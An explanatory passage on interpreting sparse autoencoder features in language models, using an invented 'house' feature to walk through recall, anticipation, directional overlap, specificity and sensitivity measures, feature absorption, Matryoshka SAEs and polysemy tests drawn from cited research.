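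The simplest explanation is that the text has already mentioned wood or a garden. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so a garden feature can be active on "house" because "garden" appeared three sentences earlier. In models like GPT-2, a token's activation vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later mentions can't be responsible. A researcher can test this explanation by deleting or replacing the earlier mentions, including indirect ones such as "lawn" and "oak", and running the model again.

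If the feature is still active, the model may be adding something that the text left out. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) measured this by taking the activation vector at a subject's last token and listing the 50 vocabulary tokens that matched it best. It then counted how many of them, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose from layer to layer and came close to 50%, much higher than at other positions in the text. This is a loose test, and some of these tokens were probably related words rather than facts about the subject, but the vector still contained much more than the subject's name.

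*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) calls this stage entity enrichment. The model loads attributes from its parameters and encodes them on the last token of the entity's name. Different layers can do this, which makes the process redundant. Both papers are about facts on particular subjects, so applying their findings here assumes that the model retrieves "wood" and "garden" in the same way for an ordinary noun like "house".

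SAE features can also be active for things the text doesn't name. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Features for California, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers were active, although the prompt names none of them. The researchers set features to zero one at a time and found that these three were among the five that most increased the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Lakers feature still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

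The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the first prompt, and the California feature was 97th. A wood feature that is weakly active in a text about a house could therefore still be a recalled attribute that the model uses, so weak activity is not a good reason to dismiss it. Templeton and colleagues call the Lakers example somewhat cherry-picked, however. On some other prompts, the features they found mostly reflected the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

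### Words that have not appeared yet

A feature can also be active because the word it represents is about to appear. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. One of their prompts ends "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active on "is". They appeared to be the same features that represent the word in other contexts, so a label such as "accountants" would be correct even though the text hadn't mentioned any.

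Hanna and Ameisen used a simple rule to find such features automatically. The feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt, and it had to either raise the score of the expected word or have that word in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. By the same rule, a garden feature that is active on the final "a" in "Behind the house there was a" and raises the score of "garden" would be a good candidate for anticipation.

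The rule alone can't distinguish anticipation from recall, because a recalled attribute often makes its own name more likely. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. They would call this planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. In the accountant example, switching off the accountant features made the model less likely to write "an", so the expected noun affected the word before it.

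Anticipation is a less plausible explanation when the word comes much later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict future tokens from the activation vectors of three models on ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This makes it unlikely that a garden feature is active on "house" because the word "garden" will appear two sentences later. However, the probes were trained on only 1,000 texts to predict the exact token, so the vectors could still contain less specific information that the text will turn to what is outside the house.

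### Broad features and their neighbours

Sometimes the only reason is that the feature's label is too narrow. The porch feature on Neuronpedia raises the scores of "door" and "shack" as well as "lawn". Someone who saw it active on a few texts about lawns could label it "gardens" and then be surprised to find it active in text about a house. If it is a feature for homes and the things around them, it should be active there.

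Broad and narrow features are often active on the same word. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features that Templeton and colleagues found included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The last feature is active on landmarks in general, so its activity doesn't mean that the model connects the bridge with Machu Picchu in particular.

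Other features are narrow when they are strongly active and broader when they are weakly active. The strongest activity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is almost entirely on references to the bridge. Its weaker activity extends to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The strength might represent how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or how central an example the text is. The SAE might have separated the features badly, the label might be slightly wrong, or other features might be interfering. They don't choose between these, and they expect that very weak activity means little. (How well a label fits at different strengths is a matter for the next section.)

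The same study looked at which features have similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. By analogy, one would expect a cottage feature to be close to a house feature, and garden and timber features to be further away, but someone would have to measure the distances to check.

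Being neighbours in this sense is different from being active together. Li and colleagues tested whether the two go together, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features once by co-occurrence in blocks of text and once by the similarity of their directions, and compared the groupings. Of the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, the best match came from the phi coefficient:

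$$\phi = \frac{p_{wg} - p_w\,p_g}{\sqrt{p_w(1-p_w)\;p_g(1-p_g)}}$$

For a wood feature and a garden feature, $p_w$ and $p_g$ are the shares of blocks in which each is active, and $p_{wg}$ is the share in which both are. The numerator of phi is the observed share $p_{wg}$ minus the share expected by chance, while lift is the observed share divided by the expected share. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it can't exceed 1, whereas the lift of two rare features can be in the thousands.

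The agreement between the groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. This shows that the agreement is real, but it is a poor measure of how large the agreement is, because with so many features even a slight tendency would be easy to detect. The groups were also very coarse. When the features were split into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. We can't infer from this that the garden feature is near the house feature. Li and colleagues also say that they have not explained why the pattern forms.

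### When directions overlap

Because of cross-talk, a strong feature can produce a reading for another feature that is absent if their directions overlap. Suppose a house feature has a strength of 10, nothing else is present, and the cosine between the house and garden directions is 0.2. If the SAE's encoder reads gardens along the garden direction, the result is

$$10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

before the threshold. With a constant of −3, the total is −1, ReLU turns it into 0 and the garden feature stays inactive. With a constant of −0.5, the feature is active at 1.5, even though the text has nothing to do with gardens. A cosine of −0.2 would have the opposite effect, and a strong house feature could then hide a weak garden.

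A researcher can check whether the garden reading comes only from overlap with the house direction by subtracting the house part from the activation vector (here, 10 times the house direction) and running the encoder on what is left. If the reading came only from overlap, it disappears. If the text mentions a garden or the model has recalled one, a separate garden part should remain.

A cosine of 0.2 is too large to be an accident. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.02 when the vectors have 2,500 numbers. A house strength of 10 would then add or subtract only about 0.2. Features for related concepts overlap more. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) found cosines of about 0.15 among features from a model of pictures of simple objects, both within categories such as colours and between attributes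 that often occur together, such as "shiny" and "metal". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap "incidental interference" when the concepts are unrelated and "structural interference" when it reflects a real relationship.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between related features can make them easier to read. The researchers trained small networks on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each network had to compress each list into a much shorter vector and then rebuild it. The words "December" and "Christmas" got overlapping directions, so when both were present, the December part helped to rebuild "Christmas". A text that mentioned every month did not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancelled out.

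The effect was stronger for "Beatles". The network could hardly rebuild the word when it was the only one on the list. It did much better in real passages, where words such as the band members' surnames were also present, and these other words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU usually kept the network from adding it. Houses and gardens could work in the same way. Because they often appear together, a small garden component in the house direction would often be a correct guess.

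How strongly related words cluster depends on the network's size and training. Prieto and colleagues saw clear groups when the network had 200 numbers to store the 10,000 words. With 800 numbers the groups were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. These networks only recorded which words were present and did not predict text, so the results show how this kind of overlap can arise, but not whether it arises this way in a language model.

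This makes the explanations harder to distinguish. Overlap may exist because the network learned that houses have gardens, so a garden reading that comes from overlap is not necessarily an error in the SAE. The subtraction test shows where the reading came from, but not whether the model benefits from it.

The SAE's dictionary can also cause the problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated ones together, because representing several features imprecisely gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one exactly. In its simulations, an SAE with enough features learned the true ones despite the correlation. If a house feature loses its garden part in a larger dictionary, the smaller dictionary probably caused the mixing. A larger dictionary can't separate features that the network itself has merged, which Elhage and colleagues found sometimes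 happened to correlated features in their small networks.

### Overlap without leakage

The leak is 10 × 0.2 = 2 if the encoder reads along the garden direction itself. Most SAEs have separate encoder weights, so the leak can be much smaller. For example, in a two-dimensional space, house could be at (1, 0) and garden at (0.2, 0.98). A text with a house strength of 10 and a garden strength of 3 then has the activation vector (10.6, 2.94). Reading along the garden direction gives 0.2 × 10.6 + 0.98 × 2.94 = 5, which is 2 too high. Encoder weights of (0, 1.02) give the correct strength, 1.02 × 2.94 = 3, because they are at right angles to the house direction.

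Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose encoder had to use the decoder's directions with SAEs whose encoder was free, using activation vectors from Pythia-160M, a small open model. In the SAEs with a free encoder, features that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but one feature's encoder weights barely responded to the other's decoder direction. A high cosine between the decoder directions of a house feature and a garden feature is therefore not enough to show that the house feature leaks into the garden feature. To test for a leak, the researcher has to take the dot product of the garden feature's encoder weights and the house feature's decoder direction.

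Costa and Tolooshams also propose a measure that combines overlap with co-activity. For features $i$ and $j$,

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. With a cosine of 0.2, joint activity on one token in 10,000 and an average product of 30 (all invented), the result is 0.0006. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are never active together score zero. During training, the total overlap in the dictionaries rose while this measure fell from its peak, so the SAEs were mostly separating features that were active together and leaving the rest alone. The measure describes how features add up in the rebuilt vector, and Costa and Tolooshams warn that it says nothing about their meaning or their effect on the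 model.

### What co-activity can show about a concept

A high lift between a house feature and a garden feature means that the two tend to be active in the same places in text. This may be because people write about houses and gardens together, which would produce a high lift even if the model kept the two concepts entirely separate. Co-activity is therefore more useful for choosing which features to test than for showing that the model connects them.

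Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activity to group features in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as a question about the capital of China, and linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt. After discarding features with a density above 1%, they switched off each group of linked features in turn. Usually only two or three groups made much difference to the answer, so most of the groups were unimportant for the task. Some correlation between layers is also expected because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a direction present at one layer is often still present at the next.

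The groups that did matter mostly had the expected effects. Switching off the China group changed the model's most likely answer from Beijing to Madrid, followed by Warsaw and Rome, so the model still gave a capital, but not China's. Switching off one country's group and turning up another's produced the second country's answer 96% of the time. Similar swaps between verbs worked 48% of the time. The labels would have been a poor guide to these groups. None of the groups for prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features whose labels were about Scotland.

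Even a full list of the active features can't be read as a list of the concepts in a text. If it could, changing one concept should change only the corresponding features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the set of active features did not change correspondingly. If someone changes the wooden house in a story to a brick one, the wood feature may stay active, and features that seem unrelated to building materials may switch on or off.

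## Is the feature active only for houses, and for all of them?

The label "houses" can be wrong because the feature is active on text unrelated to houses or inactive on some text about houses. The examples on a feature page are weak evidence about either error, because they show only the text on which the feature was most active.

Researchers use a separate measure for each. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present:

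$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{house tokens with the feature active}}{\text{all tokens with the feature active}}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{house tokens with the feature active}}{\text{all house tokens}}$$

Some papers call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, which is a different quantity.

Suppose someone has marked each of a million tokens according to whether it refers to a dwelling. The numbers in this table are invented.

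| | Refers to a dwelling | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Feature inactive | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 600/800, or 75%, so a quarter of the tokens where the feature is active don't refer to a dwelling. The sensitivity is 600/1,000, or 60%, so the feature misses two in five references to a dwelling. Accuracy would obscure these errors because only one token in a thousand refers to a dwelling. The feature and the marking agree on 600 + 998,800 tokens, or 99.94% of the total, but a feature that was never active would still score 99.9%.

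The measured specificity also depends on the mix of test texts. If the researcher tried the same feature on 500 house tokens and 500 others, it would be active on about 300 of the house tokens and probably none of the others, since its false alarm rate is only 0.02%. Its specificity would then seem to be 100%. But ordinary text has so many more tokens about other things that the same rate produces one false alarm for every three correct activations.

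Sensitivity takes more work to measure than specificity. Someone can measure specificity by checking a sample of the 800 tokens where the feature is active. To measure sensitivity, they first have to find mentions of houses, and they would need to read about 100,000 random tokens to find 100. This is probably why most of the early evidence is about specificity.

### Arabic script, which a computer can recognise

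Bricken and colleagues avoided the reading in 2023 by choosing concepts that a simple program could recognise. Arabic script was convenient because its characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For each token $s$, the program estimated how much more common the token is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

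A token that is equally common in Arabic script and in the text overall scores 0. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that occurs only in Arabic script is about 770 times (1/0.0013) as common there as overall, and scores about 6.6.

Of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active, 81% were in Arabic script, about 620 times the script's share of the text. The percentage was only 25% where the feature was barely active, but 98% where its activation was above 5.

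A feature's specificity therefore depends on how much activity counts as active. Suppose in the house example, 150 of the 200 false alarms and 100 of the 600 correct activations are weak. If the researcher ignores weak activity, specificity rises from 75% to 500/550, or 91%, but sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activity matters most, because in their one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to how strongly it is active. When they weighted each token by the strength of the activity, most of the Arabic feature's activity was on Arabic text.

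The feature did less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". A second Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits some Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature was usually active only on the last, while a third feature was active on the first. Someone who looked only at the main feature would conclude that the dictionary had missed part of the script.

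Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and the program's score (with negative scores set to 0) was 0.74. This is high, but it doesn't show how much of the gap from a perfect correlation comes from the feature being active on text that isn't about houses, and how much from it being inactive on text that is.

The program can also be wrong. To test a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used a program that looked for strings of the letters A, C, G and T. It missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing letters. The feature was active on some of these, which counted against it even though they were DNA. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic and DNA because both are easy to define, and they say that text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to define.

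### Grading by rubric

Text about houses, like text about fantasy games, is harder for a program to identify than Arabic script, which it can recognize by its characters. A program that looked for the word "house" would count the House of Representatives and miss "the place where I grew up". A longer list of words would help, but "home", "flat" and "lodge" all have other meanings, and only the context shows which one applies.

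Templeton and colleagues had the same problem with the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge the text. It graded about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 to 3. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Example for a feature labelled "houses" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The description clearly fits the marked text | Active on "cottage" in "they rented a cottage" |
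| 2 | It fits loosely, or fits text close by | Active on "driveway" |
| 1 | It fits only vaguely, or fits text further away | Active on "bank" in an article that later mentions mortgages |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the passage | Active on a soup recipe |

The four features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus judged all the strongest activations highly consistent with the descriptions, and gave lower grades as the activations weakened. The transit feature, for instance, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for which parts. Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without much increasing the reconstruction error.

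They picked the four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the grades don't show how specific typical features are. They also graded a random selection of features and found them significantly more specific than random neurons. That comparison is better evidence about SAEs in general.

The grader sees only text where the feature is active, so the grading can detect that a feature is active for things other than houses, but not that it is inactive for some houses. If a feature were active for cottages and no other kind of house, the label "houses" would still get a 3 every time.

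### Searching for what the feature missed

As a basic check on sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature. This is encouraging, but a few encyclopedia sentences are a small and very favourable sample of the ways people mention a bridge.

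Turner, Jermyn and Batson took a more systematic approach in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (July 2024). For each of the four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the passages rated 9 or higher and checked whether the feature was active on at least one of the 128 tokens in each, which is a lenient test.

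There were too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse. The other three features were inactive in most of the passages about their concepts. The brain science feature was inactive throughout a passage rated 10, which was about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attraction feature was inactive in a passage about the temple of Angkor Wat.

Some other features in the dictionary were active in more of the passages, but they tended to be less specific. The best one for brain science seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, whether or not they were about the brain. A feature that is active on every token would have perfect sensitivity to houses, so high sensitivity is only interesting if specificity is also good. One feature that did well on both responds to accounts of the history of tourist attractions,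 and it was active in every passage rated at least 9 for that concept.

These results could mean either that the features are unreliable or that their labels are too broad. The passages that activate the brain science feature include many discussions of neuroscience books and courses, so the feature may not cover nerve fibres, and its sensitivity would look much better under a narrower label. Turner and colleagues lean towards thinking that several features share each concept. They found another feature that was often active near the word "brain" where the original feature was not, but they could not account for all the clear cases by combining features.

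### Testing a feature without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove the label from the test altogether. They ask how reliably a feature is active on texts like the ones that already activate it. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 passages where the feature is active. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activity. Cut each one down to the active token and the ten tokens on either side.
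2. Show these passages to another language model (GPT-4.1-mini) and ask it to write ten new ones of the same kind.
3. Run the original model on the new passages and check whether the feature is active.
4. Divide the number of passages that activate the feature by the number written.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the writing model an automatically generated description of each feature. The passages it wrote then activated the features less often, apparently because many of the descriptions were too general.

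They tried the method on a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 passed two filters. A feature had to be active often enough to provide 15 passages, and at least 90% of its passages still had to activate it after being shortened. Without the second filter, a feature that depends on something 50 tokens earlier would look insensitive only because the passages were short. The filters exclude nearly four-fifths of the sample from the results, including rare features and those that need a long context.

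Most of the remaining features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had one of 0.2 or less. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even though each feature was tested on only ten passages. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two would score 0.5 or less. A feature with a good interpretability score can still miss half or more of the text it seems to describe, though only about 6% of these features did.

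The new passages might be bad imitations. To test this, human judges compared single passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. This difference means little because the comparison included only 24 real passages. But the judges rated only one of the 62 failures "unrelated", so the failures were clearly not nonsense.

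Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. For the same layer, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The filters removed more features from the larger dictionaries, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the trend remained when Tian and colleagues accounted for how often the features were active. It also appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested on two models.

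This kind of sensitivity is different from sensitivity to houses. If a feature is active only on estate agents' descriptions, the writing model will produce more estate agents' descriptions, and the feature may score 1.0 even if it is inactive on every house in a novel. The test shows how reliably the feature is active on the kind of text that activates it, but a separate check is needed to find out whether it is active on houses in general.

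### How a cottage feature can silence a house feature

A house feature can miss some text about houses for a well-understood reason. Suppose a dictionary contains a house feature and a cottage feature. A cottage is a house, so both should be active on the word "cottage". But the sparsity penalty is lower if only the cottage feature is active and represents both concepts, so training favors leaving the house feature inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

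An invented example shows why it happens. The first number in an activation vector represents being a house, and the second represents what distinguishes a cottage from other houses. An ordinary house is (1, 0) and a cottage is (1, 1).

| Dictionary | Directions | Active on a cottage | Penalty on a cottage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | house (1, 0), cottage (0, 1) | house at 1, cottage at 1 | 2λ |
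| Absorbed | house (1, 0), cottage (0.71, 0.71) | cottage at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly, and both have a penalty of λ on an ordinary house. The second has a lower penalty on cottages and no higher penalty on anything else, so training moves towards it. The SAE only needs to learn encoder weights of (1, −1) for the house feature, which give 1 on an ordinary house and 0 on a cottage. The label "houses" would then look right on every activating example, even though the feature was active only for houses other than cottages.

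Unlike a garden, which can appear without a house, a cottage is always a house, so nothing in the training data penalises this merger. Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature A occurred only together with feature B, the SAE merged B into A and left B inactive wherever A was present.

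The researchers tested real models on spelling, where the right answer is known for every token. One feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B is active on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed about the same amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction. The model still represented the spelling of "short", but in the dictionary that information was part of the "short" feature.

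Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. Their metric also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to other tokens. The same difficulty could arise for a late feature such as the one for dwellings at layer 25. All the results concern first letters, so they don't show how often absorption affects features for dwellings.

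Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest of their three dictionaries, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A house feature could likewise split into features for cottages, flats and mansions, each with low sensitivity to houses but together covering most of them. Splitting is less misleading than absorption because it leaves no feature labelled "houses" for people to trust.

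Researchers don't all use "absorption" in the same way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts any case where the broad feature is inactive on part of a narrower concept, which would include a missed cottage even if no cottage feature took over. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, applies the word to almost the reverse outcome, in which a single shared direction replaces the narrower features. Zhang calculates when this is cheaper for an SAE that pays a fixed price λ for each active feature. If $k$ narrower concepts are present at once and leaving out the details of each adds an error of $\alpha^2$, the shared direction costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$ and separate features cost $k\lambda$. The shared direction is cheaper when

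$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The sparsity penalty must exceed $2\alpha^2$ to produce this kind of merger when two concepts are present. When only one is present, as on the word "cottage", no penalty is large enough. The merger therefore requires several kinds of house to be present in the same activation vector.

### Forcing the house feature to stay general

The most direct way to keep the house feature active on cottages is to make it useful when there is no cottage feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this with nested dictionaries, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation vector alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss is the sum of the errors at every size. If the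 house feature is among the first 2,048 and the cottage feature comes later, the smallest dictionary will rebuild the activation vectors for cottages badly unless the house feature is active on them.

They compared the Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens. On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it accounted for 70% of the variation in the activation vectors instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

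An example closer to the house case comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "girl" and girls' names. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, its counterpart was inactive on "Lily" because that name had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for names such as Lily and Sue, as well as a general one that covered them.

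Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew, so features must miss text for reasons other than the kind of absorption this design prevents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design does not guarantee that the same useful features will appear each time someone trains a dictionary.

*Tree SAE* (2026) builds the relationship into the dictionary more explicitly by arranging features in a tree, where a broad feature should be active whenever one of its narrower features is. This condition is not enough to show that the features are related. The paper describes a narrow feature that met it only because the broad feature happened to be weakly active on the same unrelated texts. Similarly, a soup feature could be classed as a kind of house if the house feature were weakly active on recipes. In the paper's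 example, a second condition, based on how the features contribute to reconstruction, correctly identified the unrelated feature.

### Features that lose their place

A house feature in a Top-k SAE can also fail to activate because at least $k$ other features have higher activations. If a feature is just above the cut-off, a slight change in wording can make it inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this by paraphrasing texts that activated a feature and checking whether it was still active. A paraphrase of "They bought the house in May" might be "In May they purchased the home".

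In GPT-2, features that were active on most inputs nearly always stayed active when a sentence was paraphrased, but rare features often did not. The average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when $k$, the number of features allowed to be active at once, rose from 32 to 128, whereas quadrupling the size of the dictionary made almost no difference. The extra places go to features with very similar scores, so small changes alter their order. One rare feature held the last of 128 places and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the meaning of the sentence. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a researcher who looked only at the training loss would have chosen the setting with lower sensitivity.

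Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that had more active features. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Huang and colleagues looked separately at rare features, used paraphrases instead of new texts, and averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before testing it. Their results are about whole texts, so it is unclear how well they apply to a feature that is active on a single word. They counted a feature as rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, while GPT-2's house feature on Neuronpedia is active on 0.022% of tokens.

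Their repair adds a term to the training loss that penalises the SAE when features from the original text don't rank clearly above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A rare GPT-2 feature still survived only slightly more than half of the paraphrases. The gain was much smaller in a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946), and Gemma 2 9B showed no gain (0.647 to 0.639).

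Not all of those losses are faults. Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may represent a particular word or construction, which a paraphrase can remove. If "house" becomes "home", a feature for dwellings should stay active, but a feature for the word "house" should not.

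## Does the feature respond to dwellings or to the word "house"?

A feature that stays active when "house" is replaced by "home" doesn't depend on that one word. It might still respond to buildings of any kind, or to family life, rather than to dwellings. Activity on a sentence about a family at home would fit all three explanations. A researcher needs texts for which the explanations predict different activity to choose between them.

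*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies and ranks the kinds of evidence that can support a feature's label. The strongest evidence comes from tests with hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it. For a house feature, texts about a barn or the House of Representatives are hard negatives, while a soup recipe is an easy one.

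### A test set for houses

The sentences in this table are invented. Each column shows whether the feature should be active on the italicized words if that column's explanation is right. "Domestic scene" means everyday life at home.

| Text | Word "house" | Dwelling | Building | Domestic scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *house* was for sale | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Congress consists of the Senate and the *House* | yes | no | no | no |
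| The DJ played nothing but *house* | yes | no | no | no |
| The meeting began with some *housekeeping* | yes | no | no | no |
| The *bungalow* was for sale | no | yes | yes | no |
| *The place where he grew up had three bedrooms* | no | yes | yes | perhaps |
| He lives in a *caravan* | no | yes | no | no |
| La *maison* était à vendre (French for the first sentence) | no | yes | yes | no |
| The *barn* was for sale | no | no | yes | no |
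| The *timber* was for sale | no | no | no | no |
| The children had lunch in the *garden* | no | no | no | yes |

A caravan is a dwelling but not a building, while a barn is the reverse, so these two examples help show which of the two the feature responds to. None of the four explanations predicts activity on the timber, so if the feature is active there, the researcher needs a fifth explanation, such as that the feature responds to building materials. A real test would need dozens of sentences for each row, because a single noun can be unusual in ways unrelated to the concept.

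Word order also matters. When the model processes "House" in "The House of Representatives", it has not yet reached "Representatives", so even a good dwelling feature could be active. The sentences about Congress and the DJ therefore put the clue before the word. The result for "housekeeping" depends on the tokenizer. If it splits the word in two, a feature like GPT-2's house feature, which helps to complete such words, should be active on the first part. If the whole word is one token, even a feature for the token "house" may be inactive.

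The sentence about where someone grew up has no single word for the dwelling, so the researcher would use the feature's highest activity anywhere in the sentence. A longer text is more likely to contain a high value, so the texts being compared should be about the same length.

A feature that is active only in the first four rows would fail as a feature for dwellings but could be a very good one for the word "house".

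### One word with two meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran a large version of the "house" and "House" comparison. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They checked whether the strongest feature on that word in GPT-2 small was the same in both sentences. Ideally, the strongest feature would be the same only when the word had the same meaning in both.

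For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature raised the scores of "flight" and "gravity". In a sentence about the space between someone's teeth, a different feature was strongest, and it raised the scores of "occupied" and "vacated". The result for "ball" is less convincing. When the word meant a formal dance, the strongest feature raised the scores of "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". That feature seems to have more to do with spelling than with dancing, but the pair counts as a success because a different feature was strongest for the ball used in sport.

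Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. They also found that an SAE with randomly active features gets the highest possible score on pairs with different meanings, because its strongest feature is almost never the same for both members of a pair. The test therefore also needs pairs with the same meaning.

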